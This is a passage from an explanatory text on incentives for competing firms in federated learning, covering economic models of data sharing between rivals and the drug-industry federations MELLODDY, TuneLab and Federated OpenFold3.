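Hasan includes such costs and lets a coordinator pay clients to cover them. But payments do not guarantee stability. In tests on CIFAR-10 where each group divided its surplus equally, three of the five cases had no Nash-stable arrangement. Clients in Donahue and Kleinberg's model also contribute all their records. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) shows that there may be no stable set of fixed contributions if clients can choose how many records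 to supply at a cost per record.

This kind of game also leaves out competition, because each client cares only about its own error. Hasan points out that competition between groups would require a different kind of game, in which a client's payoff also depends on what happens outside its group. Competition within a group can matter just as much. C's partner gains 25 times as much accuracy as C does, so if the partner is a competitor, C is better off alone once its loss from the partner's improvement exceeds 4% of that improvement. For a client with ten times its partner's data, the limit is 1%.

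## Two rival firms: when a better shared model costs its main contributor

A company in a competitive market has to consider what its rivals will do with a better model, as well as how accurate its own will be.

In an invented example, a large firm and a small one sell the same kind of service. Trained alone, the large firm's model is 90% accurate and the small firm's is 80% accurate. If they train together, both get a model that is 92% accurate. Suppose the large firm's market share is 50% plus two percentage points for each point of accuracy by which it leads. Its share then falls from 70% before the federation to 50% afterwards, because its ten-point lead has disappeared.

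The large firm benefits from joining only if the better service makes the market grow by more than 40%. The small firm's share rises from 30% to 50%, so it would gain customers even if the market shrank by a third.

The large firm's problem is that its rival's model improves by 12 points while its own improves by two. If the small firm instead received a model with 82% accuracy, the large firm would keep its lead and its 70% share.

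The rule linking accuracy to market share here is arbitrary. Several papers instead model how customers and firms choose.

### What a rival's savings cost

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use the example of taxi companies in one city. Each company uses data on past trips to schedule its drivers, and a better model lowers its cost per kilometre. With *n* records, that cost is

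c(n) = a + b/n^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfect model, *b* sets how much there is to save, and β describes how quickly extra data help. If the companies only need to estimate an average journey time, β is 1. For a classifier it may be closer to ½, which means that the task is harder. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that both companies have the same kind of data and that training costs nothing.

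The price a company can charge depends on how much both companies supply. If these quantities are q₁ and q₂, company 1's price is

p₁ = 1 − q₁ − γq₂

The number γ measures how similar the two services are. When it is zero, the rival's output has no effect on company 1's price, and when it is close to 1, customers hardly care which company they use.

Suppose first that the companies compete by choosing how much to supply. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing only its own quantity. Company 1 then supplies

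q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂)/(4 − γ²)

and its profit is the square of this number. A fall in its own cost raises its profit. A fall in its rival's cost lowers it, because the rival supplies more and pushes the price down. Sharing all their data brings both companies' costs to the same level, so company 1 gains only if

2 × (fall in its own cost) > γ × (fall in its rival's cost)

If the companies compete by setting prices, which is usually fiercer, the 2 becomes 2 − γ².

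The company with less data always gains from sharing, because its cost falls further. Whether the company with more data gains depends on how much more it has. When β is 1, a company with four times its rival's data would lower the rival's cost by 16 times as much as its own by sharing. With γ at 0.5 and competition over quantities, it would accept lowering the rival's cost by at most four times as much as its own, so it refuses to share.

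As in Donahue and Kleinberg's model, a company with five times its rival's data improves only 4% as much as the rival. Under quantity competition, each unit the rival saves cancels γ/2 units of the company's own saving, so even weak competition (γ just above 0.08) keeps the company out.

Their formulas also give the smallest share of the combined data that the smaller company must hold before the larger one gains by sharing:

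| Similarity of services, γ | Quantity competition, β = 1 | Price competition, β = 1 | Quantity competition, β = ½ | Price competition, β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 31% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 43% | 37% | 42% |

Harder tasks make sharing more attractive because the larger company still has something to learn from extra data. But this effect is fairly small and matters less than how similar the two companies' services are.

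Tsoy and Konstantinov found the same pattern in simulations with three and four firms. The largest firm proposes a group, everyone it invites must agree, and the remaining firms then take turns proposing in order of size. Across 10,000 runs per setting, the average group was smaller when products were more alike or the task was easier.

### Taking all of a rival's data and giving little

The companies could also agree to share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume the companies agree on the amounts that maximise the product of their two gains in profit, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. The smaller company then shares everything, while the larger one may share very little.

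Suppose the companies have 4,000 and 1,000 trips, γ is 0.5, β is 1, and they compete over quantities. The larger company shares about 3% of its data, or 120 trips, and receives all 1,000 of its rival's. Even so, the smaller company's cost falls about twice as much as the larger company's. If the larger company had only 2,000 trips, it would share about 27% of them. These figures are approximations for markets where the possible savings are small compared with the profit margin.

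The larger company can share so little and still have a good model because it trains its own model on all its trips. In a federation, it might send updates based on a small sample of its data and then fine-tune the shared model on the rest.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, reach the opposite conclusion about contributions. They consider two firms, such as makers of electric cars, that use data to improve their products and compete on price. Once the firms have joined the federation, both contribute all their data. Each product's quality depends only on the pooled data, so a firm that withholds data worsens both products.

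That assumption fits firms that must use the global model unchanged. Tsoy and Konstantinov's assumption is more realistic for a firm that can personalise the model locally, and such a firm has much less incentive to contribute.

Meng and colleagues call the firm with less data a free-rider because it gains more than it gives, although it contributes everything it has.

### When the smaller firm can pay the larger one

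On whether to join at all, the two papers agree. Meng and colleagues' condition is the same as Tsoy and Konstantinov's for price competition, with gains in quality in place of savings in cost. The larger firm joins if

(rival's gain in quality)/(its own gain in quality) < (2 − γ²)/γ

The quality of the products before training doesn't affect this decision. A firm with a lot of data has the same reason to refuse whether its product is excellent or mediocre.

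Meng and colleagues also ask whether the smaller firm could pay the larger one to join. In one of their numerical examples, the gain in quality is the square root of the amount of data used. The smaller firm has 10 units of data, and the products start with qualities of 20 for the larger firm and 15 for the smaller one. Their formulas then give the following limits:

| Larger firm's data | Joins without payment if γ is below | Joins with payment if γ is below |
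|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

A payment helps only when γ lies between the two limits. Below the lower limit, the larger firm joins without one. Above the upper limit, the larger firm would lose more profit than the smaller firm would gain, so no payment could satisfy both. If their products are very similar and become more equal in quality too, the firms have to compete harder on price, and more of the benefit goes to customers.

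According to Meng and colleagues, customers gain whenever the federation forms, because better products more than make up for higher prices. The larger firm's refusal to join can therefore harm customers as well as its rival. *Federated Learning with Free-Riding in a Duopoly Market*, a workshop version of this work by Chen, adds that fiercer competition does not necessarily benefit customers. One likely reason is that fiercer competition can stop the federation from forming.

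### A test based on market share

In *MarS-FL*, Wu and Yu (2021) judge a federation by market share instead of profit. In their example, digital banks could train a model together to predict which customers will repay a loan. A large bank with more high-quality data may stay out because it fears losing customers to smaller banks.

Wu and Yu call a market δ-stable if no firm loses more than δ of its market share by joining the federation. Some of a firm's customers are loyal, some leave the market, and the rest reconsider which firm to use. Those who reconsider, along with new customers, are split among the firms in proportion to how much each firm's model has improved. For example, a firm with 60% of the total improvement across all firms gets 60% of these customers.

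The condition becomes simple if all firms have equally loyal customers who leave the market at the same rate. Each firm must then receive at least this share of the total improvement:

(its market share) − δ/f

where *f* is the fraction of customers in the new market who are choosing a firm.

Suppose a large bank has 70% of the market and is willing to lose two percentage points of it. In one of Wu and Yu's settings, 80% of existing customers are loyal, 2% leave the market, and newcomers add 10% to the original total. Then *f* is 0.28/1.08, or about 26%, and the large bank needs 62% of the total improvement. Greater customer loyalty lowers this requirement, to 53% if 95% of customers are loyal.

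In the opening example, the large firm improves by two points and the small one by 12, so the large firm gets 14% of the improvement. With 80% of customers loyal, its market share would fall from 70% to 56%. To keep that loss within two percentage points, the federation would have to limit the small firm's improvement to about 1.2 points, to 81.2%.

Wu and Yu found that federated learning was viable in all the markets they simulated, but their settings largely guaranteed this. With equal loyalty, the requirements add up to less than the total improvement whenever δ is above zero, so there is always a way to divide it to meet them. The result therefore depends on whether the server can hold back improvements from the smaller firms, which ordinary federated averaging does not do.

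The assumption about how customers choose is also questionable, because it has them respond to how much a model has improved and not to how good it is. If one model improved from 90% to 92% and the other from 80% to 82%, undecided customers would split evenly between them.

Wu and Yu also prove that every firm does best by contributing all its data. But their proof assumes that a firm's extra data improve its own model and leave its rivals' unchanged. This assumption removes the main reason a large bank would have to hold data back.

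### Sharing to compete with a stronger outsider

A firm may be more willing to help a rival when both face a competitor with far better data. *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies two retailers that each hold part of the information needed to predict what a customer wants. Prices are fixed, and a customer buys only from a retailer that offers the right product, picking one at random if several do.

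In the simplest example, each customer has two features, each either 0 or 1. One retailer sees only the first feature and the other sees only the second. Customers whose two features match want one product, and the rest want another.

Suppose that 60 of 100 customers are type 00, 20 are type 01 and 20 are type 10. Each retailer does best by offering the first product to anyone with a visible 0 and the second to anyone with a visible 1. Both are right about the 60 customers of type 00, so each sells to 30 of them. Each is also the only one right about another 20 customers, which brings its sales to 50. If they shared their data, both would be right about all 100 customers and would still make 50 sales each.

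Both retailers gain from sharing once they also compete with an outsider that knows what every customer wants. Without sharing, each retailer makes 20 sales to type 00 customers and 10 to the others, or 30 in all. With sharing, each makes about 33, because the outsider gets half the customers when only one retailer makes the right offer but a third when both do.

The retailer with the better data may still lose sales under full sharing. If the three types number 64, 30 and 6, the retailer that sees the second feature makes 36.3 sales against the outsider and its rival makes 24.3. With full sharing, each would make 33.3. Their combined sales would rise by six, but the stronger retailer would lose three.

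Gradwohl and Tennenholtz solve this with a mediator, a trusted go-between that collects both retailers' data. It tells the stronger retailer what every customer wants, but gives the weaker one this extra information for only some customers, in this example a randomly chosen 40%. The weaker retailer's sales would then rise to 27.3, while the stronger one's would stay at 36.3.

This is the highest combined total that leaves neither retailer worse off, but the stronger one gains nothing. It also gains nothing under any of their optimal schemes for this setting when one retailer starts with more than a third of the sales. Any cost of taking part would then keep the stronger retailer out.

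An outsider can also make sharing less attractive, but only if the two retailers' combined data leave some doubt about what customers want. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that when the data identify what every customer wants, sharing can raise the retailers' total sales with the outsider present if it can do so without the outsider.

Suppose the retailers learn by sharing that, in a group of 100 customers, 46 want product X, 29 want Y and 25 want Z. Without the outsider, one retailer offers X and the other offers Y, because 29 sales are better than half of 46. With the outsider, both offer X, because a third of 46 is better than half of 29. Before sharing, one retailer could not tell this group apart from customers who all wanted Z, so it offered them Z. Sharing therefore lowers the retailers' combined sales from 35.5 to 30.7 when the outsider is present, although it would raise them from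 71 to 75 if the outsider were absent.

### When the model is the whole product

Customers may have no reason to prefer one firm except the quality of its model. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, show that full sharing then harms both firms. In their market, some customers care more about quality than others, but everyone would choose the better model if the prices were equal. The firm with the better model charges more, and the other sells to less demanding customers. If the two qualities are H and L, the firms' revenues in equilibrium are

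- 4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)² for the stronger firm
- HL(H − L)/(4H − L)² for the weaker firm

When H equals L, both firms earn zero revenue. They can compete only on price, so each keeps undercutting the other until the price reaches zero.

With accuracy as the measure of quality in the opening example, both firms would lose all their revenue if both their models reached 92%. If only the small firm shared its data, the large firm's model would improve to 92% and the small firm's would stay at 80%. The large firm's revenue would rise by 19%. The small firm's would rise by 16% without any change in its model, because a wider gap in quality makes the firms compete less on price.

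Werner and colleagues designed an algorithm that lets the weaker firm improve too. The stronger firm learns from both firms' data. The weaker firm may also learn from both, but only until any further improvement would push the stronger firm's revenue below its level in the previous round. They prove that, with suitable learning rates, neither firm loses revenue in any round. If the weaker firm does not start out too good, the two also reach the Nash bargaining solution.

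In a test of the algorithm on MNIST digits, each firm had 1,000 images, mostly low digits at one and mostly high digits at the other. Both models improved, and both firms' revenues, calculated from the formulas, rose.

The stronger firm has a reason to join, but it would prefer to take the weaker firm's data and give nothing back, because for a given quality of its own model, it earns most when its rival doesn't improve. The weaker firm's revenue also starts to fall once its quality passes four-sevenths of the stronger firm's. In the opening example, the small firm is already well beyond that point, so the algorithm would give it no help.

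### Keeping help away from competitors

In many federations, only some clients compete with each other. Two hospitals in one city may compete for patients, while a rural hospital competes with neither. *FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for deciding who may learn from whom, based on the saying that the friend of my enemy is my enemy.

Each client tells the server which others it competes with. The server estimates how much each client would benefit from every other client's data, then chooses partners so that no chain of help leads from a client to its competitor. Suppose city hospitals A and B compete. If A helps a rural hospital and the rural hospital helps B, then A has indirectly helped B, so the server has to remove one of these links. Both city hospitals could still help the rural one, or the rural one could help both of them.

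The server chooses partners first for the clients whose data are most useful to the federation. For each client, it goes through the possible partners from most to least helpful and adds every one that does not create a forbidden chain.

Tan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, each with photographs from two categories. Any two clients had a 20% chance of being competitors. The approach reached an average accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 86.5% for local models and 53.0% for plain averaging within groups that contained no competitors. Plain averaging did badly mainly because the clients' data were so different, so its low score is weak evidence about the benefit of keeping rivals apart.

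Tan and colleagues also used records from ten American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Five hospitals had about 1,000 patients each and five had about 100. They assumed that three pairs of the large hospitals were competitors. They measured the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived, so guessing would score 50%.

All ten hospitals improved on their local models. The average gain was about eight percentage points for the large hospitals and 30 for the small ones. One large hospital had two competitors among the others, and its score rose only from 68.9% to 69.2%. The figures for the small hospitals are uncertain because more than 90% of patients survived, so there were very few deaths to predict.

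This rule could reassure a strong client that its updates will not reach a named rival. But it treats competition as all or nothing and does not account for cases where helping a rival might still be profitable. It therefore forbids sharing between two taxi companies of similar size, even where Tsoy and Konstantinov's model predicts that both would gain. In an industry where every client competes with every other, no client would have a partner.

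### Why the models disagree

The disagreement depends partly on what the firms are trying to protect. Suppose the market in the opening example grew by 50%. The large firm would go from 70 customers to 75, while its share fell from 70% to 50%. If it earned the same from each customer, its profit would rise, but its loss of share would fail Wu and Yu's test. A company that expects market share to bring future profits might reasonably refuse to join, while one that needs income now might agree.

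The models also differ in how much distinguishes the firms besides their predictions. Meng and colleagues find that the firm with less data always gains, and in their model customers still see the products as different after both firms improve them. Werner and colleagues find that full sharing ruins both firms, and in their market equal models make the products identical. Real companies usually also differ in brand, location or service, so prices seem unlikely to collapse completely for most of them.

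In Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, the retailers avoid a price war because prices are fixed. If prices could change, two retailers that had both learned to make the right offer might cut their prices to win the same customers and lose some of what they had gained from the outsider.

None of these researchers tested their models on market data. Tsoy and Konstantinov, Meng and colleagues, and Wu and Yu ran simulations with values they chose. Werner and colleagues calculated revenue from a formula, and Tan and colleagues used real patient records but invented the rivalries. To apply any of the profit models, a company would need to know how many customers it loses when a rival's product gets better or cheaper, and how much a more accurate model improves the product. A pilot study of the federation can measure the model's accuracy, but not either of these effects.

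## MELLODDY: ten drug companies train together

Ten competing drug companies ran a federation called MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery) from June 2019 to May 2022. All ten reported better models than they had trained alone, but it is much harder to establish how evenly they shared the gains.

The ten companies were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. According to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022), they worked with two universities and five technology partners, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the French AI company Owkin, which coordinated the project. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* puts the budget at €18.4 million. The drug companies paid €10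 million, Nvidia paid €120,000, and the rest was public money provided through a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry.

Each drug company's share therefore averaged about €1 million, spread over three years. Borfitz (2019), in *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development*, puts the average cost of bringing one drug to market at €1.9 billion, so even a slight improvement in choosing molecules could repay a company's share.

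### What the companies had to hide

The data came from assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. A model trained on past results can predict how a new molecule would behave, so chemists can make and test only the promising ones.

The companies treat these results as trade secrets because patents do not yet protect most of them, according to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022). A company that learned which molecules a rival was testing might work out the rival's business strategy. Even a list of which molecules at two companies resemble each other would be sensitive, according to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*. Hideyoshi Fuji, who led AI-driven drug discovery at Astellas, said in an interview with MELLODDY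 that the company at first doubted that federated learning could protect such data.

Each company prepared its data on its own premises, following a shared manual. Software converted every molecule into a fingerprint, a list of numbers recording which small structural fragments it contains. The companies then removed the original structures and the names of the assays and their targets. On the training platform, each assay appeared only as a column number, and only the company that owned it knew which assay the number stood for.

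Secrecy also made it harder to test the models fairly. If one company trained on a molecule almost identical to one in another company's test set, the second company's score would look too good. Similar molecules therefore had to be on the same side of the split between training and test data at all ten companies, but nobody could compare the archives. Each company therefore ran the same sorting code on its own molecules. *Paper comment*, a blog post by someone who took part in early discussions about the project, notes that splitting by chemical similarity gives lower scores than a random split but is closer to real drug discovery.

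### One trunk and ten private heads

Even when two companies studied the same protein, they rarely tested molecules on it in the same way, so MELLODDY treated every assay as a separate task. Most molecules had been tested in only a few assays, so a table of all molecules against all assays would have had results in far less than 1% of its cells.

The model had the same structure as FedPer. Its shared body, which the project called the trunk, took in a molecule's fingerprint, and each company's private head made predictions for that company's assays. One company's results could help another only by improving the trunk's features.

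The companies trained the trunk much as in FedSGD rather than FedAvg. After every batch of data, each company sent its gradient for the trunk to the server, the server added the gradients, and every company applied the same update. This avoided the drift from long local training but required a lot of communication. The software company Kubermatic, which built part of the platform, reports that the second of the three annual runs transferred about 714,000 gigabytes over three months. Computing for the third run cost about $1.2 million.

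By default, every data point had equal weight, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk. The project also tried schemes that made the companies' influence more equal, but the default produced a better federated model.

The design gave companies some reason to contribute their data. A run gave each company predictions only for the assays it had entered. A company could have held some assays back and fitted a head to them later, but those data would not have helped shape the features. The platform also allowed a shared head for standard commercial tests, such as safety panels, and only the companies that contributed to that head would receive it.

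According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official report on the project, all ten companies contributed "the better part" of their accumulated discovery data. By contrast, the larger taxi company in Tsoy and Konstantinov's bargaining model may share very little. One likely reason is that the taxi company's data directly lower its rival's costs, whereas a drug company's rivals received only better features.

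### What a rival could learn

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, call the risk of leaking training data in such a project "non-negligible". In the most basic attack, the attacker tests whether a specific molecule was in the training data. Oldenhof and colleagues report that this attack was more than 90% accurate when the attacker could see one company's update.

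Secure aggregation prevented the server from seeing any single update. MELLODDY also added a secret mask that only the companies could remove, so the server could not read the total either.

The companies had to see the total to update the trunk. A curious company could therefore still discover that one of the other nine had trained on a particular molecule, but not which company it was. It did not receive the others' private heads, assay names or measurements.

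This protection required the same ten companies to take part in every round of a run. If one company left and the signs of a certain molecule disappeared at the same time, the others could guess whose molecule it was. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could allow companies to join or leave only in groups. Differential privacy would have given a formal guarantee, but it reduced accuracy too much.

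An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform. The companies' own security experts examined the findings and the code, and all ten companies approved the result. After that, at least three companies had to review every code change before it went live.

These checks covered the software, but nobody could check whether a company had supplied its best data. The project's risk analysis assumed that members would follow the rules, because a company that manipulated its data could damage its own model more than the others'. This is a reasonable argument against sabotage, but a weaker one against a company withholding its most valuable assays, because it may lose little by leaving them out.

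### How much the models improved

*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. The project scored its models only on assays that accounted for about 100 million of those data points. Most of the rest came from quick screening tests that try each molecule at a single concentration. These tests helped train the trunk, but the project did not measure how well the models predicted their results.

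Some of the models were classifiers, which predict whether a molecule is active in an assay. Their score, AUC-PR, combines the share of active molecules that the model finds with the share of the molecules it flags that really are active. Other models used regression to predict the strength of an effect. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1 on either measure.

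The project reported its gains as improvements in "proximity to perfection":

(federated score − own score)/(1 − own score)

The federated model typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one for classification, and 2% for regression. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores before federation as 0.6 to 0.8 for classification (AUC-PR) and 0.3 to 0.4 for regression (R²). A classifier that scored 0.70 alone would therefore reach 0.712, and a regression model that scored 0.35 would reach 0.363.

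These gains are small, but companies use such models to sort enormous numbers of molecules. The platform also let each company compare its own models with the federated ones and keep whichever did better on each task, so it did not have to accept worse predictions for any particular assay.

The third measure was the range of molecules for which a model can make a reliable prediction. The project used conformal prediction, a method that can label a molecule "active", "inactive" or "either" and limits how often the label is wrong. A model's conformal efficiency is the share of molecules labelled "active" or "inactive" rather than "either". A company can calculate this share without knowing the correct labels, so it can use the measure on molecules it has never tested.

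Published figures for the gain in conformal efficiency differ:

- *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) gives a median of 5.5% and a maximum of 9.7%, but these come from interim tests before the final results.
- Oldenhof and colleagues give 10% for the typical model in the final results.
- Singhera and colleagues give a median of 12% and cite Heyndrickx and colleagues' paper for it.

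The 5.5% figure is therefore out of date as a measure of what the project achieved. The best estimate for the final run is 10%, or perhaps slightly more. Part of the difference may also come from the scale. Oldenhof and colleagues plot all three measures as the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that was closed, so a model that went from giving definite answers for 50% of molecules to 55% would have gained 10%.

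*Paper comment* adds that most of the new definite answers were "inactive". Such answers can save a company from making a useless molecule, but they don't identify a new drug.

Predictions improved markedly more than average for safety tests and for assays of pharmacokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down a drug. The same was true for assays that companies were still running, where all ten companies reported benefits. The results are therefore more useful than the averages suggest, since a better prediction has little value for an assay that a company has abandoned.

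Adding more data kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns. A company that already had a very large archive would therefore have had less to gain from other companies' results than one with a small archive.

### Did the largest contributors gain least?

Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, described the outcome the same way in Amsen's *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026): "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." He added that companies that put in a little got more. Amsen gives no figures to support this and does not say whether Buchanan worked on MELLODDY.

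This is consistent with the theory. The larger partner gains far less in Donahue and Kleinberg's estimation game, and Collins and colleagues' analysis suggests that a client with enough data can learn the shared features by itself. In MELLODDY, weighting by data volume could have further reduced the largest companies' gains. It pulled the trunk towards their data, which may have made it more like one they could have trained alone.

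The project's published results can't confirm Buchanan's claim. Testing it would take only two numbers from each of the ten companies, the amount of data it contributed and the improvement it received. Oldenhof and colleagues show how the improvements were spread across the companies but do not match them with data volumes. Even on the platform, the test scores that everyone could see were anonymous. One of the official reports listed on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, covers "aggregated metrics" for the yearly run. Secrecy about performance is understandable, because a company's score could reveal how good its archive is.

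There are two hints that the gains were uneven. MELLODDY's *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, a set of slides about the second run, reports an average rise in AUC-PR of 1.63 percentage points for pharmacokinetic assays, with a standard deviation of 0.013. If the standard deviation is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it equals 1.3 points, nearly as much as the average, and some companies would have gained very little. Kubermatic, describing the same run, reports that the partners suspected that differences in the companies' data and in the network sizes that suited them affected the results. Neither source shows that the companies with the most data gained least.

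It isn't completely clear that every company gained on every measure. Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten did, but Heyndrickx and colleagues write that each company improved its "classification or regression models". The earlier version of their paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), had "and/or". The safest reading is that each company improved at least one of the two kinds of model, on average over its assays.

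Proximity to perfection also makes gains look more equal than they are. Suppose two companies both improve by 4% on this scale, one from an AUC-PR of 0.60 and the other from 0.80. The first gains 0.016 and the second gains 0.008. If the company with more data starts with the better model, its AUC-PR rises half as much as the other company's.

Buchanan's account is plausible but unproven. Unless the project misreported its results, they rule out a stronger version of it, in which the largest contributors got no improvement in either kind of model.

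### Why they joined anyway

The companies had to decide whether to join before anyone knew how large the gains would be. Ola Engkvist, a computational chemist at AstraZeneca who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that the project was "an experiment to understand the technology". A company that expected only a small gain in accuracy could still want to learn how federated learning worked, particularly since public grants covered more than 40% of the budget.

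Astellas had similar reasons. Fuji explained that Astellas's own data were limited and that drug companies did not want to miss a new development in AI. They were also worried about Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which were trying to move into healthcare. As with Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's two retailers, the threat of a stronger outsider may have helped bring the drug companies together.

Members could also freely use any predictions produced during the project. Because the heads were private, a company could join without giving its rivals a finished model for its most valuable assays.

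Mathieu Galtier of Owkin, the project's coordinator, told Tech.eu that "no one loses out when collaborating", because federated learning had protected commercially sensitive data. But a company can keep all its data secret and still become less competitive if its rivals' models improve more than its own. None of the published results measure that effect. It was probably small, because a slightly better prediction in early research would take many years to lead to a competing drug on the market, and many candidates fail along the way.

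### After the grant

The project planned to continue after its public funding ended. CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*, an official description, described plans for a paid service that would open the technology to the rest of the drug industry. The final report gave 2023 as the expected start of follow-on activities, and the ten companies intended to use their new models in their own research. The partners also released much of the software for anyone to use.

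If the companies had sold a jointly trained model, they would have had to divide the income and, to do so fairly, measure how much each had contributed. The research project could avoid both problems. Secure aggregation hides each company's contribution. In *Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning*, Pejó and Jaramillo Velez describe measuring contributions under such protection as largely unexplored. Pejó had worked on MELLODDY's risk analysis.

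The other problem is privacy. During the project, each company kept its complete model to itself. According to *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025), outsiders who can put molecules into such a model and see its predictions may be able to tell which molecules it was trained on. The risk is especially high for molecules in the rarer classes, which are often the most valuable.

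By April 2026, Amsen was describing MELLODDY as an effort that ran from 2019 to 2022. Newer federations, including Eli Lilly's TuneLab, had learned from it but had different members and terms.

Engkvist had come to doubt that more complex federated learning was the best next step. The companies' archives mostly cover molecules relevant to known diseases, so combining them does not give models the variety they need. He suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to produce new data together and make them public. AstraZeneca has joined one such project, Ligand-AI, which is testing how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. A company with a large archive can take part without exposing any of it, but competitors that contribute nothing will also be able to use the new data.

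## TuneLab and Federated OpenFold3: newer deals between drug companies

In MELLODDY, what a company received did not depend on what it contributed. In two newer federations, companies agree on both their contributions and what they will receive before training starts. In TuneLab, which launched in 2025, Eli Lilly gives many small biotech companies access to models trained on its own data. In return, the biotechs let Lilly train those models on their data. In Federated OpenFold3, five large companies each contributed thousands of protein structures and trained on equal terms.

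### TuneLab: contributing as the price of access

TuneLab's models initially predict whether a company could manufacture a drug candidate and how the body would handle it. The second group of properties is called ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicology. These properties matter for almost any drug, and MELLODDY's gains on pharmacokinetic and safety tests were larger than average.

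Members of most federations have to commit before the shared model exists. A biotech that joins TuneLab risks much less because it gets access to models that Lilly has already trained. If it has only a few hundred test results of its own, its alternatives to joining are also poor.

Lilly's reward is better models. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, told Amsen that this was "the entire premise of the project". But no single biotech can improve them much. Suppose Lilly has 100,000 test results, each biotech has 1,000 of the same kind, and a model's error is inversely proportional to the number of results used. One biotech would lower Lilly's error by 1%, while fifty would lower it by a third.

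In this example, a model trained only on Lilly's data and one biotech's own would already cut that biotech's error by 99%. The other 49 biotechs' data could add almost nothing to that, and the biotech's own thousand results hardly change the model it receives. In effect, it contributes its data in exchange for access to the model. If it could keep that access without contributing, it would have little reason to contribute.

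The example treats all results as equally useful, but Lilly could gain more if the biotechs study molecules unlike its own. Engkvist found that the large companies' archives lacked variety, and models also need to learn from failed experiments. A biotech's small but unusual archive might therefore be more useful to Lilly than its size suggests.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, a company would refuse to share with a much smaller close competitor, because the competitor would gain far more. Lilly avoids some of this problem by choosing its partners, since a biotech with one or two early drug candidates is unlikely to take many of Lilly's sales.

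More than 600 companies applied for access when TuneLab launched, and Lilly had accepted only about 50 by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants to judge how rigorous their science is and whether the models suit their needs. Amsen presents the interviews as a way to avoid imbalanced participation. Lilly can learn from an interview whether a biotech runs careful experiments, but not whether it will later train on all of its results.

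The number of applicants is good evidence that companies with little data find the offer attractive. How much Lilly gains depends on how much fifty small archives improve its models, and Amsen's account includes no accuracy figures.

### Five companies with similar archives

Chemists designing a drug want to know exactly how a molecule sits in the protein it binds to. Co-folding models predict the shape of the two together. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3, which companies may not use commercially. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes how a large group of researchers led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University built OpenFold3, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold3 that anyone may use.

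Both models learned mainly from public structures, few of which contain anything like a drug. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds more than 240,000 structures, of which only about 10,600 include an approved or investigational drug. Drug companies have thousands more in their own archives, which they keep secret.

Apheris, a Berlin company that runs software for federated training, coordinates the AISB Network, a group of nine drug companies. The network's first project was Federated OpenFold3, which AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined by October 2025. "No single company has enough data to solve the hardest problems alone," said Apheris's chief executive, Robin Röhm, in the company's *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*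 (2025).

Röhm told Science News before the training that each company would use 4,000 to 8,000 structures. The final total was 20,167, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, or an average of just over 4,000 for each of the five companies. Since this is at the bottom of the expected range, either the contributions were almost the same size or some companies used fewer structures than planned.

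### Training in lockstep

The companies also put in equal computing power. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each used 16 Nvidia H100 processors for nearly a month. Each company changed its weights after every eight batches of data, and after ten such changes, or 80 batches, it sent its update to be combined with the others. MELLODDY's companies had aggregated after every batch, but OpenFold3 was too large for that.

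No round could end until all five updates had arrived. Apheris chose this mainly so that the companies would contribute equally, because otherwise those with faster systems might have pulled the model towards their own data. But every company had to wait for the slowest. If one company takes 24 seconds longer than the rest each round, 100 rounds take an extra 40 minutes. A company that wasn't ready at the start of a training cycle had to wait for the next one.

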